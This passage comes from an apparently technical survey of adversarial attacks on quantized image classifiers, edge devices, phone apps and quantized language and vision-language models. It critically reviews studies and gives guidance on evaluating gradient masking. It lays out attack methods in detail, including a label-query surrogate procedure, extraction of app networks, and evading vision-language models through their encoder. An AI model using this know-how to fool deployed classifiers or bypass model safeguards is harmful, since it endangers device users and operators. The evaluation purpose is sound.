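IProp beat iterated FGSM in nearly every setting on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. FGSM hardly improved after the first 30 seconds, while IProp kept finding stronger attacks. But when Gupta and Ajanthan repeated the comparison on a five-layer MNIST network, PGD with rescaled logits changed more predictions than IProp at every limit they tested.

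Splitting the problem also gives up the guarantee, because a failed IProp run doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Kim and Luedtke focus on such proofs. Their method works forwards from the input, solving small problems for single layers to tighten the constraints on the full problem, and it can verify images at larger limits than earlier integer-programming methods. They also restrict the pixels to whole levels, so the result holds for images as a device stores them.

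### Transfer between bit widths

Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks of different bit widths, especially to their one-bit network. They attributed this to misaligned gradients and to rounding, which can cancel the effect of a perturbation. *Quantization Aware Attack* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examines both obstacles.

Yang and colleagues tested ImageNet networks at ε = 16/255, about twice Bernhard and colleagues' limit, with an iterative attack that averages its gradients over steps. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded at each bit width of the target:

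| surrogate | target | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-34 | 100% | 99% | 80% | 77% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | ResNet-34 | 87% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-18 | 90% | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | ResNet-18 | 92% | 92% | 94% | 95% |

Within one architecture, the attack succeeded less often as the difference between the surrogate's and target's bit widths grew, but its success rate never fell below 77 per cent. The 2-bit surrogate did better at every target width when attacks were transferred from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, but only against targets of 5 bits or fewer when they were transferred from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34.

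Quantizing to 8 bits does little to block transferred attacks. Rehman and Shafique measure transfer by dividing the accuracy lost to transferred examples by the accuracy lost to a direct attack. Between the 32-bit and simulated 8-bit versions of one of their brain-signal classifiers, this ratio was above 0.99 in both directions. Removing half of the network's weights reduced transfer more, with ratios of 0.96 and 0.93.

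The quantization aware attack by Yang and colleagues changes the surrogate. They train a network that already has 2-bit weights and activations for one more pass through the data, switching between rounded and full-precision activations from one batch to the next. The attack then alternates between the same two modes at each step, so that the adversarial example does not depend too closely on either. The weights stay at 2 bits throughout because the network's normalisation layers can't fit the very different signals that 2-bit and 32-bit weights produce.

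With a ResNet-34 surrogate, this raised average success from 82 to 94 per cent against nine quantized networks of other architectures, and from 58 to 79 per cent against seven full-precision networks. Better gradient alignment can hardly explain gains this large, since the average cosine similarity with the targets rose only from 0.118 to 0.125. Alternation seems to matter more. Against Inception-v3, the retrained surrogate succeeded on 59 per cent of images with full-precision activations, 65 per cent with rounded activations and 75 per cent when it alternated between the two.

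### Patches and faint changes

Rounding should cancel an adversarial patch less easily than a faint change, because a patch can shift a neuron's weighted sum much further. Take a first-layer neuron with 27 inputs and weights of size 0.2. Changing every input by 0.03 in the best direction shifts the sum by 0.16, about half a 2-bit rounding step, which may or may not cross a threshold, depending on the network. A patch that changes each input by 0.5 can shift the sum by 2.7, or about eight steps, which would cross thresholds in almost any version of the network.

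Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks in Quantized Neural Networks*, made patches on 32-bit networks and tried them on quantized versions. On CIFAR-10 they used a method called LAVAN with patches of 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5 per cent of the picture. Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, added results for GAP, another patch method. The table sets some of their success rates beside those of Yang and colleagues' faint changes:

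| attack made at 32 bits | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVAN patch, CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 86% | 83% | 76% | 73% |
| GAP patch, CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 84% | 57% | 54% | 48% |
| LAVAN patch, ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 98% | – | 60% | 52% |
| faint change, ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100% | 99% | 80% | 77% |

The first row supports the idea that patches survive rounding. So does the effect of size, since a patch of 12 by 12 pixels succeeded on 85 per cent of images at 2 bits. The other rows fit it less well. GAP lost a third of its success at 8 bits, and on ImageNet the faint change transferred better than the patch. The experiments differ in their attacks and training, and ε = 16/255 is a generous limit, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it is hard to argue that patches generally transfer better between bit widths.

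Guesmi and colleagues also use gradients to explain transfer. In the 2024 experiments, the cosine similarity between the 32-bit and quantized networks' gradients was higher for patches than for PGD, where it fell to 0.08 at 2 bits. But *TriQDef* reports similarities of only 0.05 or 0.06 between full-precision and low-bit networks, and instead attributes transfer to similar edges and textures in the gradient maps. Its defence uses training to make these patterns differ between bit widths. This lowered patch success by more than 40 per cent on unfamiliar patches and bit widths, and reduced ordinary accuracy by around 2 per cent.

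### When each route is the better choice

| route | access to the target | typical work per image | main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| repaired gradient | full | tens or hundreds of forward and backward passes | a poor stand-in points the wrong way |
| integer programming | full | seconds to over half an hour on small binary networks | too slow for most networks |
| surrogate | none, but needs a similar network | a gradient-based attack on the surrogate | the surrogate's errors persist |
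| SPSA | scores | 12,800 to 1.6 million queries in the experiments described | small budgets, rounded scores, flat stretches |

For an attacker with full access, repairing the gradient is the obvious first choice. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, 20 steps of PGD take about as long as 60 queries, which is less than half a per cent of Bernhard and colleagues' SPSA budget. Even with 20 restarts, PGD would use less than a tenth of that budget. SPSA is worth adding when the attacker doubts the accuracy of the stand-in used to repair the gradient, because SPSA queries the network that actually runs.

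A surrogate suits an attacker who can make few or no queries, and it is most reliable when the target is an 8-bit version of a known network. The attacker can sometimes extract that network from the device. One surrogate gradient can also replace many queries. On images of 299 by 299 pixels, SPSA would need about 3,800 directions, or 7,600 queries, to match a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.118.

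SPSA does better relative to the surrogate as the number of steps grows, because its errors partly cancel while the surrogate's mostly remain. An attacker with score access can use both, testing the transferred example with one query and starting SPSA from it if it fails. Khalil and colleagues found a similar benefit when they started IProp from an FGSM result. Integer programming is worth the computation mainly on a small binary network, when an evaluator needs proof that no adversarial example exists.

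## Integer networks on devices, and other deployed systems

An attacker can repair a gradient only if software can backpropagate through the network. The 8-bit networks in cameras, sensors and phones usually run only forwards, and an attacker may see only the predicted label. Costa and Pinto attacked such networks with queries and concluded that 8-bit rounding makes them more robust. Huckelberry and colleagues replied that the attacks may have been unsuited to these networks.

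### Why a converted network has no gradient

TensorFlow Lite Micro, the microcontroller version of Google's toolkit, stores each weight and activation as an 8- or 16-bit integer. An integer q with f fractional bits represents q/2ᶠ. A layer's inputs, weights and outputs can each have a different number of fractional bits, so the device must rescale results during inference.

Suppose a layer multiplies one input by one weight. The input is stored as 64 with seven fractional bits, which represents 0.5. The weight is stored as 77 with eight fractional bits, which represents about 0.30. Their product is 4,928 with fifteen fractional bits. If the output has five fractional bits, the device divides the product by 2¹⁰, gets 4.81 and rounds it to 5, which represents about 0.156. The output stays at 5 until the input rises to 74. Because the stored input can only be an integer, the function's derivative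 is undefined rather than zero.

A network trained with rounding has a straight-through estimator, but one converted to integers after training does not. Costa and Pinto therefore ran no gradient-based attacks directly on their integer networks. They argue that an attacker can get a gradient only by converting the integers back to floating point, and that using adversarial examples made on that version against the integer network is a transfer attack.

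This seems too strict. Converting a stored weight back to floating point gives exactly the number the device uses, so the floating-point copy lacks only the rounding of activations. An attacker who knows the scales could simulate that rounding in the forward pass and use a straight-through estimator in the backward pass. Rehman and Shafique attacked simulated 8-bit networks this way, but Costa and Pinto did not try it.

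### Three device networks under direct attack

Costa and Pinto used three image tasks. Two of them, CIFAR-10 and Visual Wake Words, come from MLPerf Tiny, a standard benchmark for microcontrollers. In Visual Wake Words, the network decides whether a 96-by-96-pixel photograph contains a person. The third task used 1,747 pictures of coffee plants in four disease classes. Costa and Pinto trained each network in 32-bit floating point and then converted it to 16 and 8 bits, which lowered accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

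The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that remained at 32, 16 and 8 bits when each attack ran directly on each version:

| attack | CIFAR-10 | person detection | coffee plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.3 / 88.2 / 87.5 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.0 | 97.0 / 97.0 / 97.0 |
| ZOO | 24.7 / 72.0 / 87.5 | 54.0 / 69.0 / 84.0 | 92.0 / 80.0 / 97.0 |
| Square, L2 | 47.3 / 46.6 / 67.8 | 45.3 / 42.8 / 64.6 | 34.1 / 35.4 / 65.2 |
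| Square, L∞ | 6.1 / 16.4 / 82.3 | 37.6 / 40.8 / 86.0 | 59.4 / 54.0 / 78.7 |
| Boundary Attack | 7.7 / 8.0 / 6.5 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.0 | 2.2 / 0.0 / 1.0 |
| GeoDA | 11.0 / 22.0 / 13.0 | 91.3 / 91.0 / 91.0 | 0.1 / 1.0 / 4.5 |

Costa and Pinto tuned the attacks to push each floating-point network's accuracy below random guessing, then kept the same settings for the integer versions. ZOO missed this target on all three tasks. On CIFAR-10, they allowed it ten steps and five search steps for the constant c, whereas Bernhard and colleagues had allowed 100 steps and ten search steps. Probes smaller than one pixel level may also have contributed to ZOO's complete failure on the 8-bit network.

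Square Attack's L∞ version could try 1,000 changes per image, each of at most 0.015, or just under four pixel levels. The L2 version had a distortion limit of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on the other tasks. On the other tasks, its average distortion against the integer networks exceeded the limit, reaching 8.6 in one case, so these entries are less reliable.

On CIFAR-10 and the coffee plants, the score-based attacks did much worse at 8 bits than at 32, while the two label-only attacks still succeeded on most images. But these two had no fixed limit on distortion, and they needed much more of it at 8 bits. The Boundary Attack's average L2 distortion on CIFAR-10 was 0.19 at 32 bits, 0.21 at 16 and 1.38 at 8. On the coffee plants it rose from 7.15 at 32 bits to 25.56 at 8.

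### Has the boundary moved, or does the search fail?

Costa and Pinto infer that rounding moves the decision boundary further from the average image. Their evidence includes the Boundary Attack's distortion and a test with DeepFool, a gradient-based attack that looks for the shortest way across the boundary. They ran DeepFool on the floating-point CIFAR-10 network and tried the resulting images on all three versions. Accuracy was 6.6 per cent at 32 bits, 46.1 at 16 and 78.4 at 8. They also cite an earlier geometric model by Gorsline and colleagues, which predicts a greater average distance to the boundary when weights are less precise.

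Other results in the same study contradict this reading. Costa and Pinto also ran AutoAttack on the floating-point network with an L∞ limit of 0.004, about one pixel level. Accuracy on the resulting CIFAR-10 images was 7.1 per cent for the floating-point network and 9.8 per cent for the 8-bit network. A change within this limit has an L2 length of at most 0.004 × √3072, or about 0.22. So nearly nine in ten of the images that the 8-bit network had classified correctly had an adversarial example within that distance. The Boundary Attack's average of 1.38 therefore mainly reflects how well the attack searches, rather than how far away the boundary is.

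DeepFool's poor transfer can also be explained without a more distant boundary. Its images end just past the boundary of the floating-point network, so a slight shift of the boundary can undo them. At 16 bits, about half of the successful examples stopped working, as one would expect if conversion moved the boundary a little towards some images and away from others. At 8 bits, rounding the images weakens the attack further. DeepFool changed the average pixel value by about 0.001, or a quarter of an 8-bit level, and Costa and Pinto converted the examples to 8 bits before testing them, so rounding must have removed much of the change.

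Rounded pixels can also explain part of the Boundary Attack's extra distortion. Against the floating-point network, the attack finished with an average change of about 0.7 levels per changed value, which an 8-bit picture can't represent. A device that accepts only whole levels rules out some very faint adversarial examples, so the nearest one an attacker can submit may be slightly further from the original picture. The AutoAttack result suggests this effect is small.

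Square Attack's results also suggest that the search failed. The L∞ version left the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 82.3 per cent accuracy when run directly on it. When Costa and Pinto ran the same attack on the floating-point network and transferred the resulting examples to the 8-bit network, accuracy fell to 29.9 per cent. Examples transferred from AutoAttack left 9.8 per cent, even though their perturbation limit was about a quarter as large. The direct attack therefore failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 72 per cent of the test images.

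One likely cause is the rounding of the network's output. An 8-bit score has at most 256 possible values, so a probability near 1 changes only in steps of about 0.004. If there are two classes and the correct logit leads by 10, the lead must fall to about 6.2 before the reported probability drops by one step. At 16 bits, the reported probability can still change when the lead is near 10. Square Attack stalls when the score is constant, but label-only attacks do not.

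This would explain why Square Attack's L2 version did equally well at 32 and 16 bits but much worse at 8. It also fits the L∞ results, where the attack changed an average of 3,046 pixel values against the floating-point network but only 1,126 against the 8-bit one. The attack probably rejected most of its proposals because the score did not change. Costa and Pinto did not test this explanation, but they could by giving the attack the scores from before the final rounding.

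They also attribute poor transfer to gradients pointing in different directions at different bit widths. The cosine similarity they measured between the gradients of the floating-point network and those of the integer networks converted back to floating point was 0.00 on CIFAR-10 and person detection, but 0.99 on the coffee plants. However, examples from AutoAttack, which relies heavily on gradients, transferred almost perfectly on all three tasks. The zero similarities may instead come from vanishing gradients, which would fit the large share of zero entries they found even in the floating-point network.

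The choice of attack can even reverse the ranking of two networks. Costa and Pinto trained another CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples and converted it to 8 bits. It kept 73.2 per cent accuracy on AutoAttack examples made from its floating-point version, while the ordinary network kept 9.8 per cent in the equivalent test. Under direct L∞ Square Attack, the ordinary network did better, with 82.3 per cent against 79.0 per cent. A manufacturer who relied on the direct test would therefore have chosen the network that was far more vulnerable to the transferred examples.

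### Copying the network through its labels

Huckelberry and colleagues assumed that an attacker has temporary access to a device but doesn't know its weights. The attacker disconnects the camera, feeds in digital pictures and reads the predicted label from a pin on the chip. In their experiment, a second microcontroller imitated the camera and recorded the labels.

They used an existing method called Copycat CNN:

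1. Submit 50,000 pictures from the task's training data to the device and record the labels.
2. Train a surrogate on those pictures and labels for ten passes, starting from a large network already trained on ImageNet.
3. Run FGSM or PGD on the surrogate, which has an ordinary gradient.
4. Submit the resulting adversarial examples to the device.

On CIFAR-10, the surrogates agreed with the 8-bit network on 83 to 84 per cent of pictures. Huckelberry and colleagues then made adversarial examples from 1,000 test pictures with an L∞ limit of 8/255, or about 0.03, and tried them on the 8-bit network and its floating-point version:

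| attack on the surrogate | CIFAR-10, 8 bits | CIFAR-10, 32 bits | person detection, 8 bits | person detection, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.3% | 84.8% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| FGSM | 50.0% | 51.1% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| PGD | 38.0% | 40.2% | 75.7% | 74.4% |

The CIFAR-10 result shows that 8-bit rounding doesn't protect a device that reveals only labels, but it doesn't support Huckelberry and colleagues' further claim that the attack exploits weaknesses specific to quantized hardware. PGD lowered accuracy by 47.3 percentage points on the 8-bit network and 44.6 on the floating-point network. With 1,000 pictures, chance could produce that gap. On person detection, the floating-point network lost slightly more. Huckelberry and colleagues base their claim on rival attacks doing much better against floating-point networks, but that difference reflects the rivals' trouble with rounding.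 Their own surrogate attack works about equally well on both versions.

Their comparison with rival attacks is also uneven. They took the rival figures from Costa and Pinto, who limited the L∞ Square Attack to a distortion of 0.015, half the 0.03 allowed for the surrogate attack. The comparison lists this limit as 0.01, which is the distortion that Costa and Pinto measured. A fair comparison would give both attacks the same limit on the same network. However, the surrogate attack needed only labels, while Square Attack used the network's scores.

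It's also unclear how much the 50,000 queries contributed. CIFAR-10's training set has 50,000 pictures with public labels. One surrogate agreed with the device on 82.7 per cent of pictures and with the correct labels on 83.0 per cent, so it had learned the task about as well as it had learned the device's behaviour. Huckelberry and colleagues don't report results for a surrogate trained on the correct labels, which would have needed no queries. The device's answers would matter more for a task without public labels.

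To compare costs, they measured the average time per query on three commercial boards and multiplied it by the number of queries. The CIFAR-10 figures cover 1,000 pictures:

| board | surrogate, 50,000 queries | Square L∞, 1 million queries | Square L2, 2 million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUCLEO-F401RE | 3.4 hours | 67.8 hours | 135.6 hours |
| NUCLEO-G474RE | 1.8 hours | 35.3 hours | 70.6 hours |
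| NUCLEO-H743ZI2 | 0.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 18.5 hours |

The Square Attack times assume that every picture uses its whole query budget. The attack stops early when it succeeds, but the assumption is roughly right for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, where most attacks failed. The L2 time for person detection assumes 2,000 queries per picture, but Costa and Pinto allowed 1,000, so that time is twice as long as it should be.

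The surrogate's advantage also depends on how many pictures the attacker wants to change. With a limit of 1,000 queries per picture, Square Attack takes at most four minutes for one picture on the slowest board. The surrogate takes 3.4 hours to produce its first result and saves queries only after about 50 pictures.

Neither study tried SPSA. Bernhard and colleagues allowed 12,800 queries per picture. At the speeds Huckelberry and colleagues measured, that many queries would take 52 minutes on the slowest board and about seven on the fastest, where the camera's rate of 30 frames per second limits the speed. Rounding scores to 8 bits could also hide the effect of SPSA's probes, and ordinary SPSA would not work on a device that reports only a label.

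### Why label-only attacks failed at person detection

On person detection, the Boundary Attack and GeoDA failed at every bit width, and the surrogate attack had only a little success. Huckelberry and colleagues attribute this to the task having only two classes. They argue that a picture must be changed more to cross the single, simple boundary between them, and that there are no other classes nearby for it to be mistaken for. They did not test this explanation, and Costa and Pinto's results count against it. On the same benchmark task, AutoAttack examples made on the floating-point network reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 2.2 per cent with changes limited to about one pixel level, so the boundary was very close to almost every picture.

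The label-only attacks more likely failed to get started. In the floating-point test, GeoDA changed an average of 829 of a picture's 27,648 values, or 3 per cent. The changed values moved by a very large 0.5 on average, but the average L∞ distortion was only 0.03. GeoDA would produce these three figures if it replaced about three pictures in a hundred with something like noise and returned the rest unchanged. The Boundary Attack changed a tenth of the values on average, by tiny amounts, which suggests that it also left most pictures unchanged.

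The Boundary Attack has to start from a picture that the network labels differently from the photograph under attack, and Costa and Pinto drew their starting pictures at random. Random noise contains no people, so the network may label nearly all of it "no person". The attack would then have no starting point for a photograph without a person in it. But the same noise should work for every photograph that contains a person, so a lack of starting points can't explain a complete failure. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than an unusual boundary, especially as the floating-point network was equally unaffected. An attacker who lacked a starting point could use a real photograph of the other class.

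The weak surrogate attack probably has a different cause. The surrogates for this task classified only 70 to 72 per cent of pictures correctly, compared with 85.6 per cent for the target. The best of them agreed with the 8-bit target on 82 per cent of pictures, but with two classes, random guessing would agree on about half. Huckelberry and colleagues note that 50,000 queries covered only half of the training set and that a two-class label carries less information. FGSM also beat PGD on the 8-bit network, which can happen when PGD's extra steps fit the surrogate's own errors.

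Huckelberry and colleagues also warn that an attacker could print a reusable pattern on clothing to hide a person from such a camera, but they did not test this. Their attack computed a separate change for each picture and bypassed the lens, so the results don't show how well a printed pattern would work as distance, angle and light change.

### Phone apps and cloud services

On phones, gradients are unavailable partly because of the software. TensorFlow Lite, which many apps use, has no function for computing them, whatever the precision of the network. According to *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, 2024), this is why earlier attacks on apps treated the network as a black box, although attackers could already extract its structure and weights.

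Extracting a network from an app is fairly simple. *ModelObfuscator* (2023) explains that an attacker can unpack the app and use the public description of the file format to read the network's layers and weights. Zhou's tool, REOM, turns the compiled network back into a version with gradients, which allows gradient-based attacks. Zhou argues that the earlier query-based results may have understated the danger to apps, and recommends that developers test their networks with full access. As a defence, *ModelObfuscator* proposes hiding the network's information inside the app, which makes copying harder but wouldn't remove adversarial examples.

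An attacker who targets a phone app may therefore not need to query it. Costa and Pinto's AutoAttack examples, made on a floating-point network, transferred well to its 8-bit version. Examples made on the surrogate that Huckelberry and colleagues trained from labels were much less effective on CIFAR-10, even with a perturbation limit about eight times as large. The attacks and networks differed, but having the real weights probably accounts for much of the gap.

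A cloud service keeps its weights on its own computers, so an attacker relies more on queries. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues trained surrogate models on the answers of classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google, then made adversarial digits that fooled those classifiers 84, 96 and 89 per cent of the time, respectively. Ilyas and colleagues later attacked Google Cloud Vision, a general image-labelling service that returned only some of its scores. The paper that introduced the Boundary Attack also used it on two commercial classifiers from Clarifai, one for brands and one for celebrities, using only their decisions.

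These experiments show that query attacks can work on commercial services, but they did not test the effect of rounding. A service can run a full-precision network and still return rounded scores or a short list of labels, in which case an attacker would meet some of the same flat regions as on an 8-bit chip.

### Quantized language and vision-language models

People who run language models on their own computers often round the weights to 4 bits, because the weights take up most of the memory. Many rounding methods leave the activations at 16 bits, which is called weight-only quantization. The gradient should then remain usable, as it does in an image classifier with rounded weights. QLoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, confirms this in practice. It adds small trainable layers to a model with 4-bit weights and trains them by backpropagating through the rounded model.

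The 4-bit models tested in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* were produced with the bitsandbytes library, which rounds only the weights in its 4-bit mode, so the paper's warning about hidden gradients may not apply to them. The paper did not measure gradients or run gradient-based, query or transfer attacks on these models. Its security test gave six small models ten harmful requests each and counted refusals.

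The six models refused 47 of 60 requests in the full-precision test and 48 of 60 at 4 bits, so the results don't show that rounding weakened them. One of the models, a version of Llama 3.2, already had 4-bit weights in the "full-precision" test and used the same amount of memory in both tests. The paper attributes Phi-3.5-mini's poor result to quantization disabling its safeguards, but this model refused two of ten requests before rounding and three of ten afterwards. The paper also doesn't test the claims that rounding amplifies adversarial noise and that transferred attacks work better against quantized language models.

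A larger experiment points slightly the other way. In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested code-writing models from four families, with 350 million to 33 billion weights. They changed the instructions in three ways: capitalising random letters, replacing words with synonyms, and translating the text into German and back. In one case, back-translation changed "given" to "specified". The original model then wrote an incorrect program, while the quantized model still wrote a correct one.

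The quantized models were more robust in 51.59 per cent of the experiments and the originals in 42.86 per cent. These percentages are consistent with 65 and 54 out of 126 experiments. If each of those 119 results were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

Fang and colleagues also used a measure that can favour a weaker model. It divides the original model's loss of accuracy, in percentage points, by the quantized model's loss, and any ratio above 1 favours the quantized model. Suppose the original falls from 60 to 50 per cent and the quantized model from 40 to 31. The ratio is 10/9, which favours the quantized model, although it lost 22.5 per cent of its initial accuracy and the original lost only 16.7 per cent.

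More importantly, none of the three changes was chosen by searching for the model's weaknesses. An attacker who tries many rewordings and keeps the most harmful one might get a different result. The experiment therefore measures tolerance of ordinary variation in wording and provides little evidence about gradient masking.

SPSA and ZOO don't transfer directly to text, because an attacker can't change a word by 0.01. The smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove one token, the unit of text that the model processes. Changing a token shifts the model's internal values much further than ZOO's tiny probe shifts a pixel, so rounding is less likely to erase the effect completely. The harder problem is choosing among tens of thousands of possible tokens at each position.

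Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are closer to the image classifiers in the other experiments. Their input pixels can change gradually, so attacks such as SPSA could apply in principle. Probe size would again matter if the system rounds its activations or accepts only ordinary image files.

An attacker may not need the language model's gradient to fool a vision language model. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) uses only the gradient of the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Rounding the language model would not hide that gradient. An attacker who had the original encoder could use it as a surrogate, computing the change to the picture there and then trying the changed picture on the quantized system. An attacker limited to queries faces a further difficulty with a chat service,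 which usually returns a written answer without probabilities. SPSA would then need some other number to measure, such as how closely the answer matches the one the attacker wants. That number may stay the same over many small changes to the picture, even if the model has no rounding.

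## What a gradient-free success or failure shows

Evaluators often run a gradient-free attack beside a gradient-based one to check whether a network masks its gradient. Carlini and colleagues recommend this for testing defences. If the gradient-free attack does better, they treat this as strong evidence of masking. They also warn that masking is much more likely in networks with quantized or other non-differentiable layers.

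### The masking test, premise by premise

The argument behind the test has four steps:

1. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with score access can, and also has the gradient.
2. The gradient gives the slope for every input value at once, while queries give only a noisy estimate. A sound gradient attack should therefore do at least as well as a gradient-free one.
3. On this network the gradient-free attack did better, on the same images and within the same perturbation limit.
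4. So something misled the gradient attack, most likely the gradient itself.

If SPSA finds an adversarial example for an image on which PGD failed, then PGD missed an adversarial example, whatever settings the evaluator chose. The network therefore has some obscurity to PGD. This does not prove that the gradient caused the failure, because PGD can fail for other reasons.

The first premise is about attackers, and an attacker with full access can run SPSA, so their best attack can't be weaker than SPSA. But the second premise is about particular attacks, and PGD is only one way of using full access. It may use the gradient badly. An exact gradient also describes only the area very close to an image, so a wide probe can be more informative on a function with many small ripples. This limit of exact gradients hardly weakens the test, because a gradient that is correct at one point but useless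 over a distance of ε is still misleading to an attacker searching that far.

The third premise requires a fair comparison. If one attack has no cap on distortion and the other must stay within 0.03, we can learn little about gradients by comparing their accuracy figures. With unequal budgets, PGD may also lose to SPSA only because it stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack doesn't improve. At a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while query attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

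Differences in loss matter too. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, attacked ten defended CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of plain PGD, which uses cross-entropy, and with 100 steps of their own gradient attack. Their attack maximises

L = max_{j≠y} p_j(x′) − p_y(x′) + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖₂²

where p is the list of class probabilities. The first two terms measure how far the strongest wrong class leads the correct one. The last term rewards any change in the probabilities, which smooths the early part of the search, and its weight λ shrinks to zero as the attack proceeds. With this loss and a different starting point and step schedule, accuracy was 2 to 5.4 percentage points lower than under plain PGD on every network. If SPSA beats plain PGD by only a few points, PGD's loss and settings may therefore be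 the cause.

Checks simpler than a gradient-free attack can expose some badly tuned gradient attacks. An attack should get stronger with more steps or a larger perturbation limit. At an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no network can do better than random guessing. Comparing a single-step attack with an iterative one can also reveal masking. In Sriramanan and colleagues' results, a network trained on FGSM examples classified 97 per cent of FGSM images and 93 per cent of unaltered ones correctly, but seven steps of PGD cut its accuracy to 0.4 per cent. PGD therefore showed, without any gradient-free attack, that the single-step result was misleading.

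Rounding activations makes a network's exact gradient zero, so PGD has to use a substitute such as the straight-through estimator. The masking test therefore checks how well that substitute works. If SPSA outperforms PGD, another smooth approximation of the rounding, as in BPDA, may work better.

A small gap can also arise by chance, and average accuracy can hide large differences in which images each attack succeeds on. Suppose PGD and SPSA each succeed on 500 of 1,000 images, but only 300 of those images are the same. Accuracy is 50 per cent under either attack, yet PGD has missed adversarial examples that SPSA found for 200 images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the attacks image by image as well as on average. The gradient-free attack should be the only one to succeed on very few images, and the evaluator should check what those images have in common. They also recommend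 counting an image as correctly classified only if every attack failed on it, which gives an adversarial accuracy of 30 per cent in this example.

### The defences that Uesato and colleagues attacked

Uesato and colleagues tested five kinds of defence, with limits of 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table compares the attacks from earlier evaluations, which they reran, with their own:

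| defence | earlier attack | accuracy | new attack | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | PGD examples transferred from the undefended network | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | transferred FGSM | 75% | SPSA | 10% |
| denoising network, ImageNet | transferred from the undefended network | 75% | PGD on the whole system | 0% |
| random padding and resizing, ImageNet | transferred from 21 fixed versions | 36% | gradient averaged over random versions | 1% |
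| adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

In the first four rows, the earlier figure came from transferred examples. The SPSA results for JPEG compression and PixelDefend therefore show that transfer attacks had missed adversarial examples, but they don't compare SPSA with a gradient attack on the same system. Other evidence suggests that both defences masked their gradients. JPEG compression has no exact gradient. PixelDefend cleans an image through a long series of small adjustments, and its designers had reported that the gradient vanishes when backpropagated through them.

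Breaking the denoising network and the random padding did not require a gradient-free attack. The denoiser is a neural network with a usable gradient. It had won a contest against more than 100 attacks, but these were designed without access to it, so the 75 per cent came from attacks aimed at a different system. It failed completely when PGD attacked the denoiser and classifier together.

Only the last row compares SPSA with PGD on the same network. Uesato and colleagues tested 1,000 images, and SPSA succeeded on two that PGD had failed on. Since the network's accuracy was four points lower under PGD, PGD alone must have succeeded on about 42. They also plotted the final margin each attack reached on each image, and the two margins were close for almost all images. Adversarial training therefore passed the masking test, although they call the evidence far from conclusive.

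Their caution was justified. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a similar network, trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, and measured 53.5 per cent accuracy under plain PGD and 50.0 per cent under their own attack. Plain PGD had missed some adversarial examples, and SPSA, which was slightly weaker than PGD in the earlier test, would probably have missed them too.

### Why a failed attack shows less

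A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, but a failed attack is evidence of robustness only if it would probably have succeeded had adversarial examples existed. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether this condition holds in every evaluation.

When SPSA or ZOO fails, that is often weak evidence that a network is robust. Uesato and colleagues found that, with small budgets, both attacks failed on many images even against an undefended ResNet-50. Carlini and colleagues note that SPSA has many settings that are hard to tune, and that ZOO may fail when the loss is difficult to optimise. With rounding, probes can also be too small to change the output. Rakin and colleagues nevertheless counted ZOO's failure on low-bit networks as a successful defence.

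In 2019 Carlini and colleagues described randomised networks as the most common kind of network on which gradient-free attacks fail. Suppose the margin varies by about 0.1 from one run to the next, and would differ by 0.05 between the two queries of an SPSA pair without the randomness. The measured difference then has a random error of about 0.14, nearly three times the true difference. Averaging over eight repeats of the pair reduces the error to 0.05, which is still as large as the true difference. An evaluator can fix the random choices first, check that the attack works, and then switch the randomness back on. The same procedure would suit a quantized network that rounds up or down at random.

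A gradient-free attack's failure to beat PGD is weak evidence that the gradient is sound, for the same reasons. *Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a training method that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images and cites an SPSA evaluation as showing that the method does not obscure gradients. That result can rule out only the masking that this particular SPSA attack would have exposed.

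A control experiment can show whether an attack is strong enough. Carlini and colleagues recommend running the attack on a similar undefended network, or on one deliberately built to be vulnerable. The full-precision version of a quantized network is not a sufficient control. Bernhard and colleagues' ZOO attack reduced their full-precision network to zero accuracy but failed when activations were rounded. A better control tests the attack on the quantized network itself, using images for which another attack has already found adversarial examples, and counts how many of these the gradient-free attack also gets the network to misclassify.

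Random search is an additional check that takes little compute. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image. If the search finds adversarial examples that the main attacks missed, the main attacks need improvement. The evaluator learns little if it finds none, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

### The test on kernel machines

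*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* used the masking test on classifiers that don't round anything. A kernel machine scores an image x by comparing it with the training images xᵢ:

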